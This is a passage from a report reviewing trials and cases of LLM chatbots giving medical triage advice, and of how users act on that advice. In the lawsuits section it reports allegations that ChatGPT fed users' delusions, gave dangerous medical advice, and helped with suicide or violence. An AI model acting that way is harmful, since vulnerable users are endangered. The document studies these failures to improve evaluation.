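In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial that covers both steps. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two medical scenarios, such as being a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

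Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
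|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. No group using a model named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of responses or chose the right level of care in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

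Some of the loss happened because users didn't give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. But the models still brought up a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, and roughly half of those suggestions never reached the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. The share was barely higher in participants' own lists, at 38.7%, so they had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad ones.

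The level of care matters more for deferral than the diagnosis does, and the models' own mistakes about it were a large part of the problem. On their own, the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who passed on every fact and followed every recommendation would still have been wrong almost half the time. Participants in all four groups also tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough, and the chatbots made no significant difference to this.

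The advice could also depend on chance. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One model reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

None of the participants was ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old now. Current models working alone would almost certainly choose the right level of care more often, but Bean and colleagues doubted that such gains would automatically reach users. Newer trials are needed to test this.

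### Who asks the questions

The closest later trial tested whether a chatbot can get the missing facts by asking for them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses.

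Among participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate, on average, at including that diagnosis in a list of five. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that used the standard questions doctors learn and those that chose their own. These results suggest that just making the assistant ask questions could recover much of the information Bean's participants left out.

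The trial measured diagnosis, but not whether the chatbot recommended the right urgency or whether anyone followed its advice. It therefore provides little evidence about the second loss in Bean's trial, which occurred between the model's suggestion and the user's decision. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who had seen a clinician may differ from those who stayed at home. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is well behind current models.

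Users seem willing to answer questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) found that six of 15 participants worried about leaving out something important when they described their symptoms. An assistant that asks questions takes over some of the work of deciding what to mention.

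Newer models still depend on what users volunteer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models with simulated patients of different temperaments. The models scored 9 to 12 points lower with a private, hurried patient than with one who supplied more information. In one case, GPT-6 Sol stopped taking the history because the hurried patient asked it to stay focused. A user in a hurry may not have mentioned a serious symptom such as chest pain, so an assistant could still ask the one question whose answer might change its advice before it drops the subject.

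Another trial covers the stage after someone decides to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026), offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app, compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that guide people through preparing for an appointment. Users of the agents more often felt ready for the visit and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated all the versions similarly safe. The survey came immediately after the conversation, so it did not measure what happened at the appointment.

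### A clinic study with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE on patients with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a medical history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended the appointment.

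A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The rule was to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- someone was at immediate risk of harming themselves or others;
- the conversation was causing the patient significant distress;
- the supervising doctor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

The potential for clinical harm is a consequence trigger with no number attached, so the supervisor has to judge how much potential is enough.

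The supervisors never stopped a conversation. According to the preprint, they spoke to three patients, twice about emergencies. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a dangerous condition, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, a supervisor corrected AMIE about the date of an operation. Google has since announced the study's publication in a medical journal (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six conversations.

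Even without those corrections, zero stops in about 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The patients were also at unusually low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so AMIE had few chances to miss an emergency, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Every patient was also about to see a doctor anyway.

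Screening missed two patients whose pregnancy-related or mental health concerns came up during the conversation, because the reason on their appointment record wasn't what they really wanted to discuss. A chatbot open to the public would meet such patients without any screening.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made the appointments safer or more useful. Doctors who read the material beforehand found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, according to Live Well News. But in 16 of the 60 visits for which doctors returned a survey, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read it. A hand-over can therefore fail because the human hasn't seen the material, even in a clinic that agreed to take part in a study of the process.

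### What patients do after the advice

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed patients from the advice to the care they got. The study covered 1,470 adults who used a symptom checker made by Ada Health inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Ada's report lists likely conditions and recommends a level of care. Participants said what they planned to do before the assessment and again after reading the report. The researchers then looked for visits in CUF's records over the next 14 days and emailed participants who had no recorded visit. They learned what 721 of the 1,470 participants did.

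A panel of three doctors judged which level of care had been appropriate for participants who didn't go to an emergency department.

| What the panel judged | Share appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patients' plans before the assessment | 30.0% |
| Ada's advice on urgency | 77.0% |
| Patients' plans after reading the report | 35.3% |
| The care patients actually got | 64.4% |

Ada's advice was usually right, but reading its report improved patients' plans by only about five percentage points. This gap between advice and plans resembles the one in Bean's trial, but these patients had real symptoms. Many of the poor plans were probably too ambitious rather than dangerous. Half of the people whose behaviour could be traced had first planned to see a specialist, and fewer than a third did.

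The larger improvement came later, after participants had stated their new plan and the app had then shown them buttons for booking an appointment or a video consultation. Cotte and colleagues can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the advice, or from changes in the illness itself. But if the buttons caused even part of the improvement, adding a way to book to a referral may achieve more than improving its wording. This would also help with the earlier problem of homeowners who are told to consult an engineer and never do.

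For emergencies, the study's summary emphasises people who avoided an unnecessary visit. Of 96 participants who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Doctors could assess 29 of those 37 decisions and thought 27 were right. Ada had told the other two people to get emergency care, one for pneumonia and one for a suspected broken wrist, but they saw an ordinary doctor or a specialist instead.

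But overall, 152 people made an emergency visit, though only 96 had planned one. The panel judged 95 of the visits appropriate, and 54 of those were by people who hadn't planned to go. Either the assessment alerted them to the danger or they got worse over the following days, and without a comparison group nobody can tell which.

The study also doesn't give a clear rate at which people follow an emergency referral. Ada advised 186 participants to seek emergency care or call an ambulance, and the panel assessed 39 emergency visits by people who had received that advice. The share who complied could be higher than a fifth, because the researchers couldn't trace half of all participants and some people may have gone to public hospitals whose records the researchers couldn't see.

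The participants were also a small and unusual share of Ada's users. More than 16,000 people completed an assessment, but the study included only those who chose to share their report with a CUF doctor, which someone planning to stay at home had little reason to do. Users were told not to use the tool in an emergency, and CUF offers quick appointments that many public systems don't. Several of the researchers work for Ada.

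In a trial with a comparison, described by Cotte and colleagues, Kopka and colleagues found that a symptom checker raised laypeople's accuracy in choosing a level of care from 53.2% to 64.5% without increasing under-triage. Its users changed their minds about urgency in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for users of a general-purpose language model. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly gave some hospital outpatients access to a medical chatbot and matched them to their later visits, although these patients had already come to see a doctor.

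### When the assistant advises the clinician

An assistant can also check a clinician's decisions and interrupt when something looks wrong. The largest study of this in live care is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues, which covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, built the assistant with OpenAI. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal but had to look at a red one, which meant a possible threat to the patient's safety.

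This threshold based on consequences has two steps and limits interruptions by forcing attention only at the higher one. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. There was no significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so only a very large study could detect an effect on the few who are in danger.

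The design avoids both problems in Bean's trial because a clinician knows which facts to write down and can tell a useful suggestion from a poor one. The results therefore may not hold for an assistant that talks to patients directly.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

Developers can see far more conversations than any trial could include. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to roughly 1.2 million people a week.

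An estimate of something so rare is sensitive to small errors in detection. If the software that looks for these signs wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, or 0.05%, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The software will also miss people who only hint at their plans, like the user in OpenAI's example who loses a job and asks where to buy rope.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models had trouble with them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, though how much lower is unclear. The 9% therefore shouldn't be applied to the 1.2 million people.

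We don't know how many of these users saw a crisis line's number or how many called it, and both figures matter for a deferral policy. A developer can count how many users saw the number from its own records. Counting calls is harder because they happen outside the chatbot, and tracking them could frighten off people who already worry about what will happen if they disclose suicidal thoughts. A developer could still follow up later with a sample of willing users, as Cotte and colleagues did by email.

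Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read donated ChatGPT histories and found too little caution in many high-risk health conversations. Theirs is the closest study to an audit of whether assistants show referrals, but the histories don't show what users did next. Infermedica's free symptom checker, Symptomate, asks users what they intend to do, and *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 of its sessions from 2025. Intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. In Cotte and colleagues' study, only 45% of participants got the kind of care they had said they would seek after reading the report.

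### Single cases and lawsuits

In 2025, *People* magazine reported on a pregnant woman who had asked ChatGPT why her jaw felt tight. It suggested that she check her blood pressure, which was dangerously high, and then told her to call an ambulance. Doctors delivered her baby soon after she reached hospital. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT did what the threshold model recommends by using a simple test to decide whether a vague symptom justified an emergency referral.

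Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, particularly for children. Among other things, the states allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

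Neither kind of account can show how often an assistant gets referrals right. Ten terrible conversations would be one in a hundred if 1,000 people had asked for similar help, and one in a million if ten million had. The cases that become public are also unusual. A person whose life was saved has a story that newspapers want, and a bereaved family may have a lawyer. Someone who paid for a pointless hospital visit, or who ignored good advice and recovered, has no reason to tell anybody. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The pregnant woman, for example, might have called her midwife an hour later.

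Individual cases can show how a failure happens. A lawsuit can reveal months of messages, in which an assistant may have given a crisis line's number early on and then gradually stopped. A vignette with one message can't show that change. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible and to suggest a new test for it. But complaints are one side's allegations, and they may leave out parts of the conversation that a court later sees.

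### Why written tests and real use give different results

The studies with users give some support to both sides of the dispute over ChatGPT Health. OpenAI objected that the test didn't let the model ask questions, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real users leave out details. Bean's participants did leave out details, and the models did worse when participants led the conversation than on the written scenarios. Breda and colleagues found that a chatbot does better when it conducts the interview. So the result of a real conversation depends partly on whether the developer has built an assistant that asks questions, which a test that forbids questions can't measure.

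Other apparent conflicts come from studying different people. ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in its main test, whereas no supervisor had to stop AMIE in the clinic study. But the written test deliberately included patients in danger, while the clinic had already sent such patients elsewhere. The clinic study therefore doesn't show whether AMIE would do well or badly on the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

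The false-alarm rates have different denominators, as in trauma care. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to people who could have stayed at home. In Portugal, 32 of the 39 assessed emergency visits that followed Ada's emergency advice were appropriate, so 18% were needless. The Portuguese figure is a share of visits, so it excludes patients who got a false alarm from Ada and ignored it.

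Substitutes for real users have not worked well so far. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% but participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either right every time or wrong every time. Real people given the same scenario described it in different ways and drew different conclusions from the same advice. Simulations with varied personalities, such as those in *PersonaChatBench*, may capture more of this variation, but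 researchers would first have to check them against real users.
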